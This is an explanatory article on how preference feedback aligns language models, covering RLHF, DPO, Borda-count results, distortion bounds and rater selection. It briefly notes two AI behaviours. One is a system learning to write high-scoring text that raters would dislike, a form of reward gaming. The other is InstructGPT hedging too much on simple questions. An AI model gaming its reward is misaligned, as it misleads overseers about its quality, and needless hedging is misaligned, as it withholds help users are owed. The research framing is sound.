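# Aligning machine learning with population-level human expectations: why explicit feedback from vetted samples may not capture individual context

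## What does it mean to align a system with a population's expectations?

Alignment, in machine learning, means getting a system to behave the way people want it to. Most current work on it concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably make it answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at this stage, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Given the same words, a model with further training produces only the name and the dates in office.

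People can often pick the better of two answers, even though nobody has a formula for what makes an answer better, or for tact or a clear explanation. Developers therefore collect judgements from many people and fit the system to them. When they pool those judgements into a single standard of what people want, the result is population-level alignment. Individual alignment instead fits a system's predictions or behaviour to one person's judgements.

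"What people want" is a loose phrase that can refer to expectations, preferences or values. An expectation is what a person thinks a system will do, or ought to do, in a given situation, such as that a summary will stick to the article. A preference is a ranking of options, such as liking the short summary more than the long one. A value is a guiding principle, such as honesty, that a person holds more firmly and applies across situations. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found their vocabulary inconsistent, with "preference" used to mean usefulness, stylistic taste or principles of behaviour. This matters in practice because a choice between two answers records only a preference, and developers have to infer any expectation or value behind it.

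### From ratings to a trained system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors based on their results on a screening test. Researchers call people in this role annotators or labellers; "rater" covers anyone who gives deliberate judgements for training or evaluation.

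The work ran in three stages. In the first, raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Next, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons from a single prompt. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, which is higher the more likely a rater is to prefer that answer. The reward model is also a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that produces a score instead of a word.

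In the last stage the system wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalised the system for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour. Without a penalty like this, a system can learn to write high-scoring text that no rater would like, because the reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble its training data.

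Raters supply no labels at this last stage. The algorithm uses the reward model in their place, so it cannot learn anything about their judgements that the reward model did not capture.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. They did not claim to have aligned it to any broader notion of human values. They also pointed out that the raters had not written the customers' prompts. A rater had to guess from the text alone what the customer wanted.

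### The formula that turns choices into scores

To get from a pile of choices to a score for each answer, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two answers and e is the constant 2.718. Suppose answer a has a score of 2 and answer b a score of 1. Then e² is 7.39, e¹ is 2.72, and the probability that a rater picks a is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

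Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. For each recorded choice, the engineers compute the probability that the current scores assign to it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the reward model's loss. If a's score is 1 higher than b's, the loss is 0.31 when a rater chooses a and 1.31 when a rater chooses b. The training procedure adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. If 100 raters compare the two answers and 73 choose a, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is very close to 1.

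The inputs to this calculation are a prompt, two answers and which answer won. They don't include who judged, when, or what that person needed the answer for. A gap of 1 fits 73 people who firmly prefer a and 27 who firmly prefer b as well as it fits 100 people who would each pick a about 73% of the time. Pooling the choices therefore hides whether people disagree with each other or are individually unsure. Under the model, each answer has one underlying strength, and dissenting choices are noise around it.

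Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the model. A pooled model is one trained on many people's feedback with no record of who gave it. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) sort context into the person's background, the task at hand, and the immediate point in a longer exchange. They observe that current RLHF often fails to model these properly. It also tends to lose the strength of people's preferences. Lambert explains that even when raters give graded scores, developers most often reduce each pair of responses to a winner and a loser. Meta added a term for the size of the preference when it trained Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3.

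The algebra allows a developer to replace u(a) with u(a, person) and fit a separate score for each rater or group of raters. But the data would have to identify each rater. Kirk and colleagues recommended attaching a pseudonymous rater ID to every item of feedback for this sort of reason, since no later change to the model can recover identities that the dataset leaves out.

### Skipping the reward model

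Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the middle stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows in a few lines that a language model can serve as its own reward model.

RLHF looks for the system that earns the highest score after the penalty for drift. Write π(y) for the probability that the system gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) for the probability under the starting model, and β for the weight of the penalty. Mathematicians already knew the exact solution to that problem:

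π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(u(y)/β) / Z

Z is a scaling constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the solution is hard to use as it stands. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to give the score in terms of the probabilities:

u(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt and is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so the term containing Z cancels. The remaining score measures how much more likely the system is to write an answer than the starting model was. Engineers can then train the system directly on the comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the system currently ranks in the wrong order.

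DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is much simpler to run. According to Lambert, it took some months to catch on, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training). But DPO doesn't change whose expectations a system meets, because it still trains on triples (prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer) and relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

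### Where human feedback stands in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was nearly all that developers did to a language model after its initial training. It is now one part of a longer process. In mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result against a known solution or runs the code through tests, and the system is rewarded if it passes. These checks are narrow. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a check on correctness does not determine what else to reward, such as the style or length of an answer.

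Much of the remaining feedback comes from language models, which take the rater's place and pick the better answer. By Lambert's 2026 figures, this costs less than a cent per comparison, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more and sometimes over ten. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that show up systematically in the trained system.

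Developers often guide an AI judge with written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to revise its own answers, and a model also uses the list to choose between pairs of answers. A rubric is more detailed, listing criteria that an AI judge scores one at a time. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes turning the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into such criteria, including overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. AI feedback set the starting weights, which developers can then adjust.

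Lambert reports that companies still regard human data as a major technical advantage, and that research on mixing human and AI data favours sending the hard cases to people and the bulk to AI.

Alignment can still be "population-level" under these newer methods, because a company could stop using human raters altogether and still fit its system to one standard for everyone. In arithmetic, a checker can safely ignore who asked, since the answer is the same for everybody. But somebody has to choose written principles, and these normally apply to all users alike. Developers usually write rubrics for a particular prompt or subject area, and seldom for a particular person.

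### Explicit and implicit feedback

All the human judgements described so far are explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose to evaluate an output. Examples include ratings, rankings and clicks on a thumbs-up button. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone else infers a judgement, such as where a reader looks, how the mouse moves, whether a user rephrases a question, or what an author changes in a draft.

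Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, trace the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback to information retrieval, the study of search systems. A person giving explicit feedback on search results uses an interface made for the purpose and knows that the system will treat the response as a judgement of relevance. With implicit feedback, the person is doing their own task and may not know that the system is making inferences from it. One system they review asks users to rank charts from one to five with a slider. Another lets analysts organise documents by dragging them around a screen, and infers from the movements which documents belong together.

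Research on training agents with human help defines explicit and implicit feedback slightly differently. Metz and colleagues report an earlier classification, which they consider rather broad. In it, explicit feedback is what an observer gives consciously and a reward model can use directly, while implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, needs interpreting first. This definition and the information-retrieval one agree on most cases. They can differ when a user knows that the software learns from corrections but corrects a paragraph only because it is wrong. The information-retrieval definition classes that correction as implicit feedback, since the user's aim is a better paragraph.

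Explicit feedback takes effort and interrupts what people are doing. Implicit feedback is a by-product of what they already do, but inferences from it can be wrong, because a long look at a sentence may mean interest, confusion or disbelief. Some designers combine the two. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe a visualisation tool whose makers used eye tracking to guess what interested the user, considered the guesses noisy, and added a form where users could state their interests.

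### The objection

In *POV Learning*, Werner, Christ and colleagues (2024) write that developers mostly align systems with a population as a whole, using vetted samples, typically of explicit feedback. A vetted sample here is feedback from screened raters, or feedback that researchers have filtered by hand before training. Werner and colleagues object that these data do not retain the context that makes up one person's view of one situation. They argue that a system aligned to an individual can predict that person's judgements significantly better. They propose eye movements as a source of the missing context, and tested the idea on people judging captioned pictures.

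Werner and colleagues aim to predict disagreement between raters, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as noise. Their models take as input both the material a person is judging and a signal from that person. The argument for this approach rests on four claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others.

Pooling people's ratings loses information, because a single score for each answer cannot also record who liked it. We need evidence to know how much it loses. If people mostly agree about a kind of answer, or differ only at random, a pooled model loses very little.

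Werner and colleagues' argument also depends on vetted ratings being a poor measure of individuals. This would be a problem even for a developer who kept each rater's data separate. Raters may be unlike the users, may answer differently on another day, or may reward qualities that they would not endorse if asked. If their ratings were stable and honest, the simple remedy would be to keep the explicit feedback and record who gave each rating.

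The case for eye tracking also depends on behaviour revealing the context that ratings leave out, and it might reveal very little. Gaze or mouse movement could reflect the layout of the page more than the reader's opinion, or could repeat the information in a rating, which costs much less to collect.

Finally, training on an individual's data has to improve the result. One person produces far fewer judgements than a crowd, so a personal model can lose more from the shortage of data than it gains from the fit. Werner and colleagues measure success by how well a model predicts a person's own assessment, but a system could accurately predict which answer a user will like even when that answer doesn't serve the user best.

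## What happens to disagreement when everyone's judgements are pooled?

A model trained on pooled judgements gives each answer one score, even when the raters wanted different things, so the score is a compromise between them. Theorists have shown that the compromise standard training reaches matches a voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers end up using this rule even when they mean to take no position on how to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

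### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give hidden context a formal definition. They write the worth of an answer to a rater as u(a, z). Here a is the answer, which the model sees, and z is everything else that mattered, which it doesn't. The training data contain only an average over z:

p(a, b) = share of judgements in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting as half

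From these shares the pooled model has to produce a single score for each answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use this notation to describe four familiar difficulties. The first is partial observability, where a rater knows or responds to something missing from the data, such as the day of the week. The second is multiple objectives, where a developer merges judgements that raters made under different instructions. The third is a population of diverse raters, where z is the rater's identity. The fourth is noisy or irrational choice, where z is a random error that changes from one judgement to the next.

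A drawback of this broad definition is that it counts both a passing lapse of attention and a lasting difference of opinion as hidden context, although only the difference of opinion gives a developer any reason to treat two people differently.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

The main theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* is that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count of an answer is its average win rate, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn rival in a randomly drawn judgement. In an election with three candidates, this is equivalent to giving a candidate two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place.

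A short proof appears in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training settles when no small change to any score would reduce the loss. Setting the derivative to zero for answer a gives this condition:

average win rate the model predicts for a = average win rate of a in the data

The right-hand side of the identity is the Borda count. On the left, every answer is compared with the same set of answers, including itself (counted as a tie), so its predicted win rate depends only on its own score and rises with it. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

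Two examples with invented numbers show what the rule does to disagreement. The first uses a story from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a company builds an assistant for high school students applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

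Suppose that 80% of users are richer students who prefer the other content by 1 unit, that 20% are poorer students who prefer the grant information by 10, and that a unit means the same for everyone. On average, the grant information is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. If each student chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, a richer student picks the other content 73% of the time and a poorer student almost never does. The pooled share for the other content is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.58, so the reward model scores it higher and training teaches the assistant to leave the grant out.

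The minority loses because a strong preference and a much stronger one produce nearly the same choices. A student who gains 10 units from the grant information picks it almost every time, so a student who gains 100 can hardly pick it more often. With these numbers, low-income students would have to make up about 32% of the raters before the pooled model favoured the grant, compared with 9% if the model went by average utility.

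The second example has three possible answers and five raters. Three raters rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to both B and C. But B wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Probability in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
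| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce the middle column. The best fit matches each answer's average but not the individual pairs, and it reverses the result between A and B. If the developer had never generated answer C, the same five people's judgements would have produced a model that scores A above B.

Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable. No rater ranked B last, while two of the five ranked A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding broadly acceptable answers and penalising polarising ones. The classic complaint is that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Majority rule has its own problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, such a cycle becomes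 almost certain as the number of raters grows.

Average utility isn't clearly the better standard either. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's utility with a percentile on that person's own scale, then averaging. This shrinks extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the grant, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

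The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three raters who like A best report their ranking as A, C, B, then A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4, so A wins. Raters would need some idea of how others will vote to do this on purpose, but they have an incentive to do it whenever they care how the finished system behaves.

Pooling judgements often causes no problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with average utility when deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Raters who make random mistakes at a similar rate on every answer meet this condition. Problems arise when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as it is with the grant.

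### Predicting a spread of scores

A pooled model could at least report where raters pull in different directions. That is the purpose of distributional preference learning (DPL), the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version it outputs a mean m and a spread s, which define a bell curve. The probability that a beats b is then

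P(a preferred to b) = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With means of 2 and 1 and spreads of 1 each, a wins 76% of the time. If both spreads are 3, it wins 59% of the time. Training widens the spread of an answer whose results don't fit any single score. A second version drops the bell curve and assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

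The team tested DPL on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which each item is a conversation with two candidate replies. The labels mark the more helpful and honest reply in half of the items and the more harmless reply in the other half. When the halves are merged, the instruction that annotators followed becomes hidden context. To measure its effect, the researchers used r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves account for, with the rest coming from hidden context.

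| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of r² detected the conflict without information about which instruction applied to which item. But they give very different values for the same data, so r² is better suited to comparing datasets than to measuring how much disagreement a single dataset contains.

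The researchers also collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful reply the higher score in 25.1% of pairs. A model trained on helpfulness alone did so in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained on harmlessness alone in 3.7%, though the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising a helpful reply.

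Ranking replies by DPL's mean scores did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Ranking them by a pessimistic score, the value at the bottom 1% of the predicted range, improved the results because it penalises replies that split opinion. This cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the version with ten scores and to 20.3% in the other. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to a little over 66%.

This is a useful warning system, but it doesn't show a developer who wants what. A wide spread around an answer about grants would look the same whichever students were asking for it. DPL also treats disagreement between raters the same as individual raters' indecision, since both are hidden context by definition.

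### How much can pooling cost the average user?

The grant example shows that pooling can pick the answer that is worse on average, but not how large the loss can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive bounds on that loss. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

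In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A number k sets how strongly differences in utility affect those choices. If a user picks an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of cases, k is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable when each user supplies a single comparison. Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that values one answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority gets no value from that answer and a tiny amount from all the others. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits 50-50. The data are then pure coin flips, so no method can find the minority's answer, although its average utility is the highest. From this they derive a floor for every method:

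distortion ≥ (k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

For k = 4.6 the floor is 2.34, which means that even the best method can guarantee only about 43% of the achievable average.

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the floor. Without using scores, it looks for a system whose answers beat those of any other permitted system at least half the time on average. Its guarantee holds regardless of how the developer chooses the pairs or how close the new system must stay to the starting model.

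The bounds for RLHF are weaker, and they also apply to DPO because the two are equivalent in this analysis. When the system can move any distance from its starting model, RLHF's distortion is above the floor but no higher than the square of the floor, or about 5.5 for k = 4.6. When that distance is limited, the worst case grows exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

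The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. Suppose nearly every comparison involves answer c, but the starting model almost never writes c. The system has to choose between a and b, and their scores mostly reflect how each did against c. If a minority strongly likes b, b can score higher than a, even if a is far better on average.

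These are the worst cases the assumptions allow, so they don't estimate what happens in a typical dataset. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF fares when the compared answers come from the starting model, which would remove the mismatch. Haghtalab and three other researchers returned to the subject in 2026, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their paper's title, which suggests a milder verdict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites that paper.

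### What does it help to know about the raters?

If anonymous comparisons lose information, the obvious remedy is to record more about who made them. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) worked out what different amounts of that information make possible. They group people into types with similar utilities, and their goal is a single system that maximises average utility across types.

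With anonymous data, no algorithm can find the answer with the highest average utility in every population, however many comparisons a developer collects. One of their proofs runs roughly as follows. If everyone's utilities are multiplied by ten and nine completely indifferent people are added for each original member, the average utility of every answer stays the same, but nine choices in ten become coin flips. With larger multipliers and correspondingly more indifferent people, the data approach pure noise whichever answer was best, so they can't reliably identify the best answer in every such population.

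A 73-27 split can mean either firm disagreement between people or uncertainty within each of them. Two judgements from each person are enough to help distinguish these cases, even if the people are anonymous. If everyone is firm, a person asked twice gives the same answer both times, but if everyone is unsure in the same way, the two answers match only about 61% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions and use it to estimate how people would have answered if asked the same question twice. This gives them the variance of preferences across people. They add that variance to DPO's formula as a correction, though the result is still an approximation of the average.

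They also prove that no estimator of the kind used in most practical training can consistently recover this variance from anonymous data. DPL does predict a spread from anonymous comparisons, but it does so by assuming, among other things, that the scores of the two answers vary independently, so the accuracy of its spreads depends on that assumption.

At the other extreme, a developer could ask one person of each type to judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a version of DPO then converges on the right system, using only the pairs on which all the types agree. Suppose there are two types, one that prefers a by 1 unit and one that prefers b by 3, so b is better by 2 units in total. Both choose a in 3.5% of cases and both choose b in 25.6%. Before rounding, the ratio of the second figure to the first is e², or about 7.39, and its natural logarithm is the 2-unit difference.

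Surprisingly, the other 71% of judgements have to be discarded. With more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that converges on the right system must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Unanimous pairs are likely to become rare as the number of types grows, so most of an expensive dataset goes unused. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores uses all of the data, but takes more compute and storage. Knowing who the raters are therefore does repair the average, but the methods that need less compute and storage repair it only partly.

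Asking each rater for more detailed answers is another way to learn more from the same people. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each win 60% approval. A yes-or-no question makes them look alike. A finer scale could show that opinions cluster at the extremes on abortion and near the middle on traffic.

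The team asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and converted the answers to coarser scales. They then used some workers' answers to predict the spread of opinion among the rest. One method averaged the responses and adjusted the result towards a prior guess, while the other used a trained model that could learn patterns in how people answer. The two methods performed almost equally with binary feedback. The trained model needed about 44% fewer people to perform as well as the averaging method on a five-point scale, and about 54% fewer on the 11-point scale.

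Simple averaging performs worse because it reduces each response to a yes or no at every step of the scale. To estimate how many people score 3 or below, it counts only those who did and ignores whether the others scored 4 or 10. Developers lose the same kind of detail when they convert graded ratings into a winner and a loser. However, the experiment covered social attitudes in one country, and its participants did not compare answers from an AI system.

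### Which assumptions fail in practice?

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of the Borda theorem for an idealised reward model. It assumes that raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the data are unlimited, and the model can give any answer any score. They tested it under conditions close to these, using artificial options, some with a fixed value and others with a value that depended on chance. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility.

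In practice, comparisons aren't spread evenly across answers, because a language model writes the candidates and produces some kinds of answer far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, provided that both answers in a pair come from the same distribution. The Borda count then becomes a win rate against the answers the model tends to produce, so the ranking depends on the sampling. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two types of user and three answers in which raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data.

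Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers used the answers to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth option had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each option appeared in comparisons altered the Borda winner.

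Paraphrases cause a related problem. A model asked for several answers will often give the same one in slightly different words, and each copy counts as another opponent. In the example with five raters, B wins because all five prefer it to C. Extra copies of C would widen B's lead over A even if no rater changed their opinion.

Data are also limited. A prompt may have only a handful of answers with one or two judgements each, so the reward model has to infer the rest from similar prompts. Halpern and colleagues point out that it must generalise to new answers, new prompts and new people at once. A real model's form also restricts the scores it can give. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues for models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater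 prefers the first, which a true Borda count would never do.

Small decisions about data preparation also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Training on those labels ranks answers by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule), which would make A the winner again in the example. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, RLHF also follows pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training losses that correspond to other classical voting rules. Borda therefore results from one common training method, and a developer who dislikes it can choose another. None of these changes would recover how strongly raters feel, which binary choices don't record.

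The theorem also applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt can reveal some of the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this in their HH-RLHF experiment. The helpfulness half of the data consisted mostly of ordinary requests, while the harmlessness half contained many attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The prompt therefore indicated which standard applied, and a reward model trained on both halves scored the replies accordingly.

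To hide the context again, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 and the human raters followed the same instruction, their labels matched only 63% of the time, which the researchers said was similar to their own agreement with human raters. The r² and jailbreak results therefore show that DPL can find a conflict deliberately built into a dataset, but not how much conflict an ordinary dataset contains.

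A pooled model can therefore serve people differently when their prompts reveal how they differ. For example, the reward model could learn to favour grant information in reply to students who mention that their parents can't afford tuition. But the label may come from someone other than the person who wrote the prompt, as it did when InstructGPT's raters judged answers to customers' prompts. The prompt then includes some of the customer's context, but not the rater's circumstances or how the rater read the instructions.

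## Who gives the feedback, and what does vetting leave out?

Developers usually decide who may give feedback, what those people should look for, and which judgements to leave out of the training data. Each decision removes some error but can also remove real differences of opinion.

### How developers choose and filter raters

In the research that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, almost all the feedback used to steer language models came from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. In at least 13 papers, the authors did part of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts or judging results. Authors also influence other people's feedback when they write the guidelines.

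OpenAI documented in detail how it selected raters for InstructGPT. It recruited candidates through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It wanted raters who were alert to the preferences of different groups, but for legal reasons could not hire contractors by demographic. Candidates flagged texts likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked sets of answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, setting a cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these replies out of seven, with a cut-off of six. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team applied the cut-offs loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

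The researchers kept guiding the raters after hiring them, with training, written instructions and a shared chat room for difficult cases. The finished model hedged too much on simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward admissions of uncertainty. They also told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

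After screening, the training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so the raters were a little under halfway from chance to full agreement. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77% of the time, so screening did not visibly increase agreement.

OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data they had trained on. This small gap is evidence against the idea that pooled models fail on anyone outside the training pool, but it is little evidence of how well they work for people unlike the raters. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States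 or Southeast Asia. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data rarely show where raters disagreed.

Anthropic made different choices in the same year. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that the company chose its crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than filtering them by agreement. It banned a small number who did very poor work and mostly let the rest decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

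Much less is public about practice in 2025 and 2026. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether InstructGPT-era screening is still typical. Some public datasets have become more open. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of five people's scores for each answer, but an update added the individual scores.

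Developers can also filter judgements after collecting them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes several common methods: keeping only the majority's label, asking raters to discuss an item until they agree, and dropping items on the grounds that disagreement shows they are too hard. These methods all assume that each item has one correct label, which is often doubtful for preferences. An analysis cited by Xu and colleagues found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error.

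### What the public datasets record

Public datasets differ in whether they record who made each judgement. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) compared several public datasets to find one for testing a personalised system. The table combines that comparison with details of Community Alignment from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Persistent rater ID | Information about the rater | Judgements from one person |
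|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | Survey of stated preferences | About 18 rated exchanges on average |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Country, gender and politics, with written reasons for some choices | Enough from many raters to analyse them individually |
| OpenAssistant | Yes | No stated preferences | Median of fewer than five contributions |
| Chatbot Arena | No | None | Not traceable |
| HH-RLHF | No | None | Not traceable |

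Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. OpenAssistant is a crowdsourced collection of conversations in which different people contribute different branches, so one person rarely judges a full set of answers to the same prompt.

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the 2023 review, also led the team behind PRISM (2024), which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants first completed a profile survey, in which they rated how much they cared about values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. They then talked with language models, and the researchers encouraged them to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Persistent IDs link these scores to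 the survey, and also allowed a later follow-up experiment with PRISM participants.

Participants' average scores in PRISM vary widely, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Differences in taste explain only part of this variation, because participants started their own conversations. Someone with a low average may score harshly, or may have chosen a difficult subject or received poor answers. PRISM is therefore better for comparing scores given by the same person than for comparing two people's views of the same answer.

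Community Alignment, from 2025, gave its participants the same instruction as PRISM, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came independently from many models, while in Community Alignment a single model wrote four candidates under an instruction to make them express diverse values. In its study of 15,000 people in five countries, the usual responses of 21 leading models had varied much less than people's preferences did. If all the answers on offer express the same outlook, even a perfect record of raters' choices cannot show that a rater wanted a different one.

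DICES (2023) collects safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a deliberately wide range of raters and treats their disagreement as information. It therefore shows how people from different demographic groups judge the same conversation, which PRISM does poorly.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy did not check whether anyone in these datasets judged the same answers twice, which would help separate lasting preferences from lapses of attention.

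### Do the raters and the setting change what a model learns?

Movva and colleagues examined seven feedback datasets to find out which qualities made an answer more likely to be chosen in each. Their method represents the meaning of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe data with a few active features, reduces the difference to 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. A language model uses examples to describe each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. Across the datasets, predicting choices from these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

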